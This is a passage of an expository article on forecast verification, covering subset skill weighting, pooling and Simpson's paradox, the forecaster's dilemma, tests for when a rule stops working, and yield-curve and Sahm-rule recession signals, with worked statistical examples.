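| Ordinary cases | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 | +0.20 |
| Hard cases | 0.2 | 6 | 7.2 | −0.20 | 0.2 × 6/2 = 0.6 | −0.12 |
| All cases | 1.0 | 2 | 1.84 | 0.08 | 1.0 | +0.08 |

Compared with the reference forecast, the rule halves the error in ordinary cases but increases it in hard ones. A user who sees only the overall skill of 0.08 will miss this difference and conclude that the rule helps a little. If she can recognise the hard cases beforehand, she can use the reference forecast for them and raise her overall skill to 0.20 without improving the rule.

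The hard cases make up a fifth of the total but have a weight of 0.6, because they account for 1.2 of the 2.0 points of the reference forecast's average error. Each subset's weight is its share of cases multiplied by its relative reference error, which equals its share of the reference forecast's total error. The weights therefore always add up to 1, and overall skill is an average of the subset skills that gives more weight to subsets with more of the reference error.

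The same arithmetic applies to real data, such as Finley's tornado forecasts. His skill relative to a constant forecast of "no tornado" was −0.86. In March he made 44 errors where the constant forecast would have made 13, a skill of −2.38. In April and May he made 51 errors where it would have made 38, a skill of −0.34. March had 13 of the 51 tornadoes, so its weight is 13/51 and it contributes −0.61 to the overall skill. April and May contribute the other −0.25. March accounts for 70% of the shortfall, though it had only 28% of the cases.

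Richling and colleagues use invented data to show how much the weights can affect overall skill. They divide 60 years into two halves, in which a forecasting system has skills of 0.15 and 0.08. The simple average would be about 0.12, but the overall skill is 0.09 because the reference forecast made most of its errors in the later half, which gives the two halves weights of 0.09 and 0.91. Halving the system's error in the earlier half raises its skill there from 0.15 to 0.58, but raises overall skill only to 0.13. A similar improvement in the later half raises overall skill to 0.51. A developer who looked only at the skill in each half could therefore spend years working on the earlier one, where improvements add little to overall skill.

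However, a subset with a large weight is not necessarily the best place to seek improvement. Richling and colleagues point out that a poor reference forecast leaves more room for gains, but may also indicate that the cases are inherently hard to predict.

### Ocean phases and decadal temperature forecasts

Richling and colleagues applied the formula to a German system that predicts temperatures several years ahead. Surface temperatures in the North Atlantic swing slowly above and below their trend, a pattern called the Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation. Earlier studies had suggested that the ocean's starting state affects how accurate the forecast is. Users know that state before the outcome, so they could act on any difference it makes.

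They scored ten-year forecasts started in each year from 1960 to 2012, using the average temperature in years 2 to 5. Each forecast gave probabilities for three categories (below normal, normal and above normal), and they measured error with an extension of the Brier score to ordered categories. They then sorted the starting years by the oscillation's phase (negative, neutral or positive).

The reference forecast in the main comparison was a set of simulations that did not start from the observed state of the ocean. Over a part of the Atlantic west of Europe, the system's overall skill was about 0.1. Its skill was about 0.3 for forecasts started in the positive phase and close to zero for those started in the other two phases. The reference was about equally accurate in all three phases, so the weights had little effect, and the positive phase contributed about 0.08 of the overall 0.1.

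The weights mattered more in the comparison with an older, lower-resolution version of the system. Overall, the newer system had no skill relative to the old one.

| Phase at the start | Skill relative to the old system | Old system's error relative to its average |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Neutral | positive | 1.4 |
| Positive | −0.55 | 0.5 |

Richling and colleagues found that the negative and positive phases reduced overall skill by similar amounts, and together cancelled the gain in the neutral phase. They advise developers to look for faults in both. Skill was lowest in the positive phase, where the new system's error was 55% larger than the old one's. But the old system's error in that phase was only half its average, so the increase was small in absolute terms.

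The evidence for these findings is weak. Dividing 53 starting years among three phases leaves few in each, and the contributions in the main comparison were not statistically significant. The results also changed somewhat with the choice of region and the index used to define the phases. The study is better evidence for the usefulness of the formula than for a dependable link between ocean phase and forecast skill.

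Forecasters of road conditions have far more data. In *Application of Multi-Dimensional Stratification in Forecast Verification*, Baldwin applies the same formula to 9.3 million pairs of forecasts and observations from about 1,500 roadside stations in the United States, as part of work on predicting where roads will freeze. Raw error appeared to fall as one of the radiation measures rose. This could mean that the forecasts were better in those conditions or that the roads were easier to predict, so the formula includes the reference error. Baldwin describes the relative reference error as a measure of how challenging a subset is, and divides the cases by both predicted surface temperature and hour of the day. He names the choice of features as the main difficulty, since there are many candidates. If forecasters try enough features, some subset will look bad by chance.

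Conditions can also change which of two systems is better, and a single ranking would hide this. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a traditional physics-based model and a machine-learning model. *Conditional Verification of ECMWF Medium-Range Forecasts* (Pyrina and Haiden, 2025) reports preliminary results showing that performance depends strongly on the weather pattern and the terrain. High-resolution physics simulations greatly improved forecasts near the ground in mountains, while the machine-learning approach could bring substantial gains even over flat land in certain conditions.

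### Pooling cases with different base rates

Forecasts can show skill when subsets are combined even if they show none within any subset. Suppose it rains on 10% of days at one site and 90% at another, and the forecaster at each site announces the local base rate every day. Neither forecaster can tell which days will be wet, so each has zero skill relative to the local base rate.

Each forecaster's Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the score for the two records pooled is also 0.09. But the pooled base rate is 50%, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Measured against that forecast, the two forecasters together have a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, which comes entirely from knowing which site is which.

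The size of the effect follows from a standard result about variances. If every site's forecaster announces the local base rate, the pooled skill is

variance of the local base rates / (p̄ × (1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the pooled base rate. In the example this is 0.16/0.25. For two sites with base rates of 1% and 3%, it would be only 0.005. Pooling is therefore harmless when base rates are nearly equal and seriously misleading when they are far apart.

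Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated the problem with two imaginary islands. They drew each island's daily temperatures at random around a fixed average, which was above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. The forecasts were random draws from the same distributions, unrelated to the actual weather, and the event to predict was a temperature above zero. They generated 40,000 days for each island, pooled the forecasts from both, and scored them with three widely used measures. The forecasts appeared skillful on all three, and more so as the islands' average temperatures were moved further apart.

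Hamill had run into the problem himself when he published a score for five-day wind forecasts that was better than his experience led him to expect. Hamill and Juras checked real rainfall forecasts using a threat score, which compares correct forecasts of rain with all the occasions when rain was forecast or fell, after allowing for lucky hits. The scores at individual locations averaged 0.28, but putting all the locations into one table gave a score of 0.42.

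Hamill and Juras accept that skill can be measured relative to the pooled base rate, but they argue against doing so because it credits forecasters with knowledge that anyone at the site already has and makes real improvements harder to see. In the two-site example, a perfect forecaster would score 1 and one who knew only the local base rate would score 0.64, a difference of only 0.36. The pooled figure is appropriate only for a user who does not know which site a forecast is for, and few users are in that position.

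Hamill and Juras suggest two remedies. One is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature in the top third of the local record. Richling and colleagues similarly divided temperatures into three equally common categories. The other remedy is to calculate the scores separately wherever base rates differ and then average them, weighting each site by its number of cases.

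An average of this kind differs from the overall skill in the subset formula, even when both use local reference forecasts. In an example from Hamill and Juras, forecasters at two places each announce a 5% chance of rain for one day, which turns out dry. The base rate is 5% at one place and 25% at the other, so the skills are 0 and 0.96. The simple average is 0.48, but the overall skill is 0.923, because the place with the higher base rate has 96% of the reference error. In the table of ordinary and hard cases, the simple average is 0.36 and the overall skill is 0.08.

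Which average to use depends on the purpose. Overall skill shows how much total error the rule removes, which matters to someone who bears the consequences of every error. The average of the separate skills treats each case equally, but it becomes unstable where the reference error is tiny. At a site where it rains on one day in a thousand, a forecaster who always says 10% has a skill of about −9.8, which could outweigh good results elsewhere. Printing the separate figures next to any average avoids this problem, and Hamill and Juras ask authors at least to state which method they used.

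Hamill and Juras, in *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, describe the error as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data differs from the pattern in every part. The paradox can also reverse a comparison between forecasters. Suppose Ann is right on 90% of easy days and 60% of hard days, and Ben is right on 85% and 50%. Ann is better on both, but if four-fifths of her days are hard and four-fifths of Ben's are easy, she is right 66% of the time overall and he is right 78%. The reversal cannot happen when both forecast the same days. When they forecast different days, one can compare them by applying their conditional figures to the same mix of easy and hard days. With equal numbers of each, Ann would be right on 75% of days and Ben on 67.5%.

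### Why sorting by outcome misleads

For conditional accuracy, the conditions must be defined using only features known before the outcome. People often break this rule without noticing, because they tend to ask whether a forecast was good only after something has gone wrong.

Consider a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 days and an 80% chance on another 100. It rains on 20 days of the first hundred and 80 of the second, so she is perfectly calibrated. Someone now picks out the 100 days when it rained and averages what she had said:

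(20 × 20% + 80 × 80%) / 100 = 68%

It rained on all of those days, so 68% looks too low, and a rival who announces 100% every day looks perfect. But over all 200 days, her Brier score is 0.16 and his is 0.50, which is as bad as always saying 0%.

No calibrated forecaster can avoid this unless she is always certain. If p̄ is her average forecast, her average forecast on the days when the event occurred is

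p̄ + (variance of her forecasts) / p̄

Here that is 0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68. This value reaches 1 only if every forecast is 0% or 100%. Sorting by forecast doesn't create this distortion, because it is the ordinary calibration check, which any calibrated forecaster passes.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows that the same thing happens with quantities. A supermarket predicts daily sales for thousands of products. The products that sold the most on a given day include many that had an unusually good day, so even a calibrated forecast will usually have been too low for them. Every product that sold nothing looks overpredicted, because its forecast was above zero and could not have been negative. Most people would say that an ideal forecast should average 1,234 units for products that sold 1,234, but a calibrated forecast may not.

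The forecast a good forecaster would have made before a given outcome also depends on the range of cases. Tichy gives the example of a noon temperature of 10°C. Forecasters probably predicted something lower if this was Oslo in January, and something higher if it was Dallas in July. He recommends grouping products by predicted sales and comparing each group's average sales with its average prediction. Each group must cover a narrow enough range of predictions to show differences and include enough products to average out chance.

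*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem after the position it puts forecasters in. If the public judges them only after disasters, a forecaster who always predicts disaster will look best, and one who reports her honest beliefs will look incompetent. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Judging whether a low estimate of the risk was too low requires the record of all occasions with similar estimates, not just one earthquake.

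Lerch and colleagues measured the distortion in a simulation with 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a part that forecasters could know, with a variance of 1/3, and noise with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster predicted the knowable part. The unconditional forecaster always predicted the long-run average of zero. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every prediction. The researchers compared the three forecasters' mean squared errors over all the cases and over only those with outcomes above 1.64, roughly the top 5%.

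| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is about ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall, but better on the extreme cases. Very high outcomes mostly occur when the noise is high, and nobody can predict the noise. When the outcome is 2, the knowable part averages only a third of that, or 0.67. The perfect forecaster is then too low by 1.33 on average, and the extremist is too high by 1.17. In further simulations, the perfect forecaster ranked above the extremist on extreme cases when the noise was small. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

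Judging models only on extreme outcomes also changed which one looked better in real economic forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, a model with coefficients and volatility that changed over time beat a simpler model that kept them fixed. But the simpler model did better when they looked only at the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation. For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models even appeared to predict better a year in advance than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

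They cite similar evidence about people. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that, in a *Wall Street Journal* survey, the economists who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. Correctly predicting a rare event may therefore be a sign of poor judgement.

Sorting cases by outcome can still be useful. The share of tornadoes that Finley forecast is one such figure, and people living in a tornado's path have good reason to ask for it. It is misleading on its own, because always forecasting a tornado would raise it to 100%. Peirce's measure guards against this by penalising false alarms. The *Forecast verification* guide suggests dividing cases by season, region or the intensity of the observations. Season and region are known in advance, but observed intensity is not, so measuring accuracy only for heavy rain or strong winds can lead to the forecaster's dilemma.

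The way someone collects cases can also select them by outcome. For example, a list of AI systems that caused harm leaves out every system that did not. On that list, a safety test that fails every system would look perfect, and a well-calibrated test would look too lenient. Judging the test also requires systems that caused no harm, both those that passed it and those that failed.

### Scores that give extreme events more weight

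Readers may still care more about extreme events than ordinary ones. The obvious response is to keep all the cases but count the extreme ones several times. Lerch and colleagues explain why this fails too. Suppose that rainy days count five times in the Brier score, and a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p. If she announces q, her expected score is

5p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Her expected weighted score is lowest when she announces q = 5p / (5p + 1 − p), where p is the chance of rain she believes. If she believes the chance is 20%, her best announcement is 56%. The ordinary Brier score gives her no reason to misstate her beliefs, but the weighted score does. In the extreme case, where only the rainy days count, her best announcement is always 100%.

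The remedy is to attach the weights to the question instead of the outcome. A forecaster of a quantity can state a whole probability distribution, which implies a probability that the outcome will be at or below any threshold z. Call this F(z). For each z there is a Brier score, and adding these up over all thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for such forecasts. The weighted version is

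∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at or below z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) can be 1 for thresholds above 1.64, say, and 0 below. Every case still counts, including the ordinary ones, but only through the probabilities that the forecaster gave to high outcomes.

The weighted score penalizes the extremist's false alarms. When the knowable part of the outcome is zero, he gives an 85% chance that the outcome will exceed 1.64, while the perfect forecaster gives 2%. On most such days, the outcome is below 1.64. In the simulation, the weighted score (lower is better) was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. In the economic data, the more flexible model again did better than the simpler one in most comparisons when the weighted score was used.

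The method requires probability forecasts. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for a rule that predicts a single number, so anyone testing such a rule has to score it on all cases, or on subsets chosen according to its predictions or conditions known in advance.

Weighted scores also do little to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one. In the economic data, the differences between models were generally less statistically significant with the weights than without them. In simulations with 100 cases, raising the threshold could favour the wrong forecast. If no outcome passes the threshold, the best score goes to whoever gave extreme events the lowest probability, whether or not that probability was right. For example, if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in each of 100 cases, there is a 37% chance that none will happen. If none does, a forecaster who put the risk at 0.1%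 will score better than one who correctly put it at 1%.

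## Detecting when a rule has stopped working

A regime is a period or state of the world in which the relation between a rule's input and the outcome is roughly stable. A rule that predicts well in one regime may fail in the next, and its overall record can take years to show the change. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) gives an example in which both the Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters predicted too little US inflation in the 1970s, then too much for two decades after 1980. Averaging the errors over the whole period would have hidden much of the problem because they had opposite signs.

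### Causes of failure over time

Sometimes a rule stops working because the inputs have moved to values where it was always weak, even though the relation has not changed. The invented rule that did well in ordinary cases and badly in hard ones had an overall skill of 0.08 when a fifth of the cases were hard. If half are hard, its average error rises to 3.85 and the reference error to 3.5, so its skill falls to −0.10, even though its error within each group stays the same.

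In other cases the relation itself changes. Rossi cites Pesaran and Timmermann's finding that oil prices were an important predictor of share prices in the 1970s but later lost that importance. To distinguish this from a shift in inputs, a user can compare the rule's accuracy on similar inputs before and after the failure. If the errors on those inputs have grown, something other than the mix of cases has changed.

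People can also change the outcome a rule predicts by acting on the rule. Suppose that strong demand this year would add 2 percentage points to inflation next year. A central bank that knows this can raise interest rates enough to offset the increase. Inflation then no longer rises after years of strong demand, and someone who looked only at the record would conclude that demand has no effect. If the bank stopped responding, the old pattern would return. Traders can also erase a pattern by buying shares as soon as they expect the price to rise. Similarly, a published AI benchmark can lose its predictive value once developers train their systems to do well on it.

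How to repair a rule depends on why it stopped working. If the inputs have shifted, the user can keep the rule for the cases it suits. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, she has to estimate it again. If people are responding to the rule, a new estimate may fail as soon as they learn of it.

Rossi recommends testing the forecasts themselves rather than testing whether a model's coefficients have changed, because such changes are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. For example, suppose the outcome is y = bx + noise, where x averages zero. The rule predicts bx, and the reference forecast is always zero. The rule's advantage in mean squared error is b² times the variance of x. If x becomes less variable, the advantage shrinks even though b is constant. If b changes while x hardly varies, the forecasts barely get worse.

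### Testing the average loss difference

Tests of this kind start by comparing the rule with its reference forecast on each date t:

dₜ = loss of the reference forecast − loss of the rule

The loss can be any measure of error, such as squared error. A positive difference means the rule did better on that date.

In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test of whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. With T dates and an average difference of d̄, the statistic is

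DM = d̄ / √(V / T)

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k dates apart. In practice, statisticians give less weight to covariances between distant dates, which they cannot estimate well. The covariances matter because a forecaster who misjudges one quarter often misjudges the next for the same reason, so 40 quarters may contain much less evidence than 40 independent cases. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average and T is large, DM falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

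The test requires no knowledge of how the forecasts were made, so it can compare a statistical model with an expert or a rule of thumb. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data with Applications to OECD and IMF Forecasts*, extended the approach to many countries at once. They found little difference in accuracy between OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. They also warn that two forecasters can be equally accurate overall even if each is better for a different group of countries.

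The same can happen with periods. Suppose a rule beats its reference by an average of 2 points in 8 quarters and loses by an average of 0.5 points in the other 32. The gains and losses each total 16 points, so the average difference and DM are both zero. The test would not show that the rule helped in some quarters and hurt in most.

### Testing whether known features predict the difference

If a forecaster could recognise those 8 quarters beforehand, she would use the rule only then. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, devised a test for this situation. Its null hypothesis is that nothing known when the forecasts are made helps to predict which will be more accurate:

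E[dₜ₊₁ | information available at t] = 0

The user chooses q features that she knows at time t, such as a constant and an indicator of weak business surveys, and puts them in a list hₜ. She then multiplies each feature by the next loss difference, which gives Zₜ₊₁ = hₜdₜ₊₁. If the null hypothesis is true, these products should average about zero. The statistic for n forecasts is

GW = n × Z̄′ Ω⁻¹ Z̄

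where Z̄ is the average of the products and Ω is the average of ZZ′, a q × q matrix that measures how much they vary. Under the null hypothesis and with many forecasts, GW approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of q squared, independent standard normal variables. With two features, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time.

When the features do no more than sort dates into groups, the matrix formula reduces to a sum with one term for each group:

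GW = Σ (sum of d in the group)² / (sum of d² in the group)

In the example, let half of the differences in each group lie 1 point above that group's average and half 1 point below.

| | Quarters | Average d | Sum of d | Sum of d² | Contribution to GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak surveys beforehand | 8 | +2.0 | +16 | 40 | 6.4 |
| Other quarters | 32 | −0.5 | −16 | 40 | 6.4 |
| All | 40 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 12.8 |

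The average difference is exactly zero, but a value of 12.8 would arise by chance only about once in 600 trials. After such a result, Giacomini and White suggest regressing past differences on the features and using whichever forecast has the lower predicted loss. Here, she would use the rule after weak surveys and the reference forecast otherwise. The average loss would be 0.4 points lower than with either forecast alone, though she would still need to check this gain on held-out data.

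Forecasts over longer horizons need a correction because their errors overlap. Two year-ahead forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of events. To correct for this, Ω includes covariances between nearby products, much as V does in the Diebold–Mariano test.

The test can miss a pattern if the user leaves out the feature that drives it. Adding every feature she can think of doesn't solve this, because the threshold rises with the number of features, from 5.99 for two to 18.3 for ten. The test also needs a long record, and few rules of thumb have one as long as the 368 months Giacomini and White used in simulations for a 2003 version of the paper. In those simulations, the test detected a correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 between consecutive loss differences more than half the time, with a 10% risk of a false alarm.

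Researchers also dispute whether the test's null hypothesis can be true. Giacomini and White designed the test for models that forecasters keep re-estimating on a moving window of recent data. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the null hypothesis cannot be true in that setting and is often false even when there is nothing to estimate. If so, a significant result is weaker evidence of a useful difference than it appears.

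### Following the difference through a moving window

Often nobody knows which feature to test. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, therefore follow the relative performance of two forecasts through time. Their fluctuation test adds up the loss differences in a window of m dates and moves the window along the record:

Fₜ = (sum of d over the m dates around t) / √(m × V)

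The fluctuation test uses the most extreme value from all the windows, and at least one of many windows is likely to look unusual by chance. Its threshold for a 5% test is therefore about ±3.2 when each window covers a fifth of the record, compared with the usual ±1.96 for a single window chosen in advance.

Suppose the 8 good quarters in the example came in a row. With windows of 8 quarters and no correlation between neighbouring quarters, V is 80/40 = 2, and the window that covers the good run has F = 16/√(8 × 2) = 4. The test detects the change without using the business surveys. Allowing for correlation would increase V and lower F, perhaps below the threshold. If the good quarters instead came in four widely separated pairs, no window would contain more than two of them. F would be only about 0.25 in the windows that contain a pair, apart from noise, while GW would still be 12.8.

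The fluctuation test is suited to lasting changes, and what it can detect depends on the length of the window. A long window blurs short failures, while a short one contains little evidence. The results also lag, because a reading centred on a given date needs half a window of later data. Giacomini and Rossi offer a separate test for a single permanent reversal, in which one forecast is better up to some date and the other afterwards.

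Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2024), in *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data*, used the fluctuation test to find when newspaper sentiment improves forecasts of economic growth. They scored the tone of coverage on six topics, including unemployment and monetary policy, in about 27 million articles from 26 newspapers in Germany, Spain, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Their reference forecast already used past growth, other economic data and business surveys, so sentiment could help only by adding information that these lacked.

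Sentiment helped on average over the 52 quarters from 2007 to 2019, reducing the mean squared error by more than 20% in some countries at some forecast horizons. An average of the six sentiment forecasts significantly beat the reference in all five countries at horizons longer than about five months.

The researchers then ran the fluctuation test with windows of about ten quarters. In Spain, Italy and France, the improvement came largely from the recession. In Germany, sentiment about the economy in general probably looked useful because of its accuracy in the 2011–2013 recession. In the United Kingdom, the same measure beat the reference only at the shortest horizon, around 2015. Someone who relied on the average result would have expected help in ordinary years and often got none. The five countries also went through largely the same downturns, so the evidence for a recession effect is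 weaker than their number might suggest.

### Relations that switch between states

If a relation differs between recessions and expansions, a model can use separate coefficients for each:

yₜ₊₁ = a(S) + b(S) × xₜ + noise

where S is the state of the economy at time t. The difficulty is knowing S at the time. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the official dates of recessions. It deliberately waits until it is confident that it will not have to make major revisions. Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, lists its delays for the six recessions since its creation in 1978. The committee announced them an average of 6.3 months after they began, with a range from 3 months in 2020 to 11 months for the recession that began in January 2008. The recessions of 1990–91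 and 2020 were already over when it announced that they had started. A rule that depends on official dates can therefore look excellent in a study of the past, but nobody can use it in real time.

Markov-switching models treat the state as hidden and estimate its probability from each new figure. Suppose that an expansion has a 5% chance of turning into a recession each quarter, and that a recession has a 75% chance of continuing. Suppose also that a fall in output is six times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. If the economy was certainly expanding last quarter, the chance of a recession before this quarter's figure arrives is 5%. A fall in output raises it to

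(0.05 × 6) / (0.05 × 6 + 0.95) = 24%

A second fall raises the probability to 63% and a third to 85%. The low starting probability guards against false alarms but delays detection. According to Michaillat, two Markov-switching models signalled the 2008 recession only in January 2009, a month after the committee announced it. Data revisions can also delay detection. In January 2002, the published GDP figures showed no clear recession in 2001, but by the end of 2002 the revised figures showed three successive quarters of decline.

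Aarab (2019), in *The Aligned Economic Index & the State-Switching Model*, avoids the delay by defining the state with interest rates that investors can see immediately. The yield curve shows the interest rates on government debt of different maturities. Long-term rates are usually higher than short-term rates, and the curve is inverted when long-term rates are lower. Aarab calls a month a "down state" if, at any point in the previous nine months, the ten-year rate was equal to or below the three-month rate.

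The study combined 16 predictors into an index and used it to forecast the next month's return on US shares above the riskless rate. It tested these forecasts from 1980 to 2017 against a forecast equal to the historical average return.

| | Skill with one relation | Skill with a relation for each state |
|---|---|---|
| All months | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Down states | −0.079 | 0.017 |
| Other months | 0.043 | 0.045 |

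Nearly all the benefit of switching came from the down states, where the single relation had done worse than the historical average. Using anything from 3 to 12 months instead of nine gave similar results. But the test period had only a few inversions, so the down-state figures rest on a few episodes rather than many independent months. The data also end before the long inversion that began in 2022.

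### The inverted yield curve

Many investors treat an inverted yield curve, by itself, as a forecast that a recession will follow. A ten-year rate partly reflects the short-term rates that investors expect over the next ten years, so an inverted curve suggests that they expect short-term rates to fall. Central banks often cut rates when the economy weakens.

The rule that an inverted yield curve predicts a recession needs a time limit before anyone can score it, because another recession will come eventually. Two years is a common choice. By the usual count, the curve inverted before all eight US recessions from 1969 to 2020 and gave one false alarm, in the mid-1960s. The record is impressive but short, and the 2020 success looks like luck, because the curve inverted in 2019, when bond investors could hardly have foreseen the pandemic that caused the recession.

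The signal can also disappear just when people need it. Michaillat describes a yield-curve model whose recession probability peaked at 50% in April 2007. By 20 August 2008 it had fallen to 0.1%, although the recession had begun that January. The probability fell because the Federal Reserve had cut short-term rates, which made the curve slope upwards again. Aarab's nine-month window delays this problem.

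The curve inverted again in late 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years. The NBER's dates, which Michaillat reports up to August 2026, include no recession after 2020. The NBER could still announce one that began recently, but almost two years have passed since the long inversion ended.

Economists have offered several explanations. One is that investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates because inflation would fall from its 2022 peak, not because the economy would shrink. If so, the inversion signaled something different from most earlier ones. This explanation is incomplete, because inversions in the 1970s also coincided with high inflation, and recessions followed. A second is that central banks had bought so many long-term bonds that long-term rates were unusually low, which made an inversion more likely at any given level of recession risk. A third is that many homeowners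 and firms had borrowed at low fixed rates before 2022, so higher rates hurt them less than in the past.

The relation may not have changed, although each explanation implies that it did. Counting the latest inversion, recessions followed eight out of ten signals. A rule with that success rate will sometimes produce a false alarm even when the regime hasn't changed.

### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm designed her rule to show quickly that a recession has begun, so that the government could send money to households without waiting for the official announcement. It detects recessions rather than predicting them. The calculation has three steps:

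1. Average the unemployment rate over the latest three months.
2. Find the lowest such average in the previous twelve months.
3. Subtract the low from the latest average, and signal a recession if the difference is at least 0.5 percentage points.

In July 2024 the rule signalled a recession. The unemployment rates first published for May, June and July were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, which average 4.13%. The low of the previous year was about 3.6%, so the difference was 0.53 percentage points.

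Until then, the rule had a good record. It had signalled all seven recessions that began between 1973 and 2020, and it uses data that statisticians barely revise. In a comparison that Michaillat quotes, its signals came an average of 2.7 months after a recession began and 7 months at the latest. Over a longer period, the unemployment rate looks like a weaker basis for a rule. Michaillat tried 4,356 ways of turning it into a recession signal, and none identified all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2025 without a mistake.

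The 2024 signal was a false alarm. Sahm doubted at the time that a recession had begun, and pointed to growth in the labour supply, partly from immigration. In a labour force of 1,000 people, for example, 35 unemployed people make a rate of 3.5%. If 12 more people start looking for work and 6 of them find it, 41 out of 1,012 are unemployed. The rate has risen by 0.55 points to 4.05%, which would trigger the rule if it lasted. Yet nobody has lost a job, and the number of people in work has grown from 965 to 971. In most recessions, unemployment rises because firms lay people off. The rule gives the same signal in both situations because it uses only the unemployment rate.

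Labour supply may not explain everything. Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez had proposed a rule that uses the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in job vacancies, so it signals a recession only when both change. It also gave a false alarm in 2023–2024. New workers can reduce vacancies by filling jobs faster, but vacancies would also fall if employers wanted fewer workers. The labour market did slow down, but without the wider decline in activity that defines a recession.

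Michaillat's own method builds 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies, and keeps those that identify every past recession without a false alarm. He simulated how it would have performed since 1978, using only earlier data to choose the rule at each stage. It signalled all six recessions before they were officially announced, by an average of 5.2 months. But in July 2024 it put the probability of a recession at 100%.

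Once the data included the slowdown, the method selected a different rule, which makes no mistakes from 1929 to 2025 and gives a recession probability of 0% for August 2026. The perfect record is weak evidence because Michaillat selected the rule for having it. The margin is also narrow, since the new indicator reached about 0.47 points outside a recession and its lowest peak during a recession was about 0.53.

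His earlier results show how quickly perfect records can end. In the data up to 1977, 5,797 rules correctly identified all nine recessions. After two more recessions by the end of 1982, only 34% of those rules still had a perfect record.

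## How much evidence a limit on a rule needs

If a rule does badly in a subset of cases, the reason may be a real limit on the rule or chance, and the fewer cases in the subset, the harder it is to tell which. Splitting a record by season, terrain or date therefore quickly reduces the evidence available for each subset.

### Comparing two groups

Suppose that a rule is right in 90% of cases under ordinary conditions and 80% under some other condition. A user who tests for this gap runs two risks. She may see a gap that does not exist, and by convention she keeps that risk to 5%. She may also miss a real gap. The chance that a test detects a real gap is its power, and 80% is a common target. The number of cases she needs in each group is

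n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For 90% against 80%, n is 199. For 90% against 85% it is about 685, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

A record of 400 cases is thus just large enough for one even split. Each further yes-or-no feature halves the groups again.

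| Features used to split 400 cases | Groups | Cases per group | Power to tell 90% from 80% in two of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 51% |
| 3 | 8 | 50 | 29% |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 16% |

If a rule fails in 10% of cases in one group and 20% in another, a comparison with 50 cases per group will probably show no significant difference. A significant result would overstate the difference, because the observed gap has to reach about 14 percentage points to count as significant, and the true gap is 10.

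Conditions under which rules fail are often rare, which increases the number of cases needed to test them. If the suspect condition covers a tenth of cases, the user needs 990 cases, 99 from that condition and 891 others, compared with 398 for an even split. Developers of language tests have often ignored such calculations. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing AI test scores, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that many standard test sets were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed.

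### Searching through many subsets

A user who does not know where a rule fails will try many subsets. If the rule is equally accurate in all of them, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent subsets, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest protection is to name the suspect subset before looking at the results, ideally with a reason to expect the rule to fail there. A single test then has the usual 5% risk of a false positive.

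If she has to test all 20, she can divide the 5% by 20 and count a result only if it would arise by chance less than 0.25% of the time. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall risk below 5% even if the subsets overlap, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. But she then needs a larger sample to tell 90% from 80% with the same power, 380 cases per group instead of 199.

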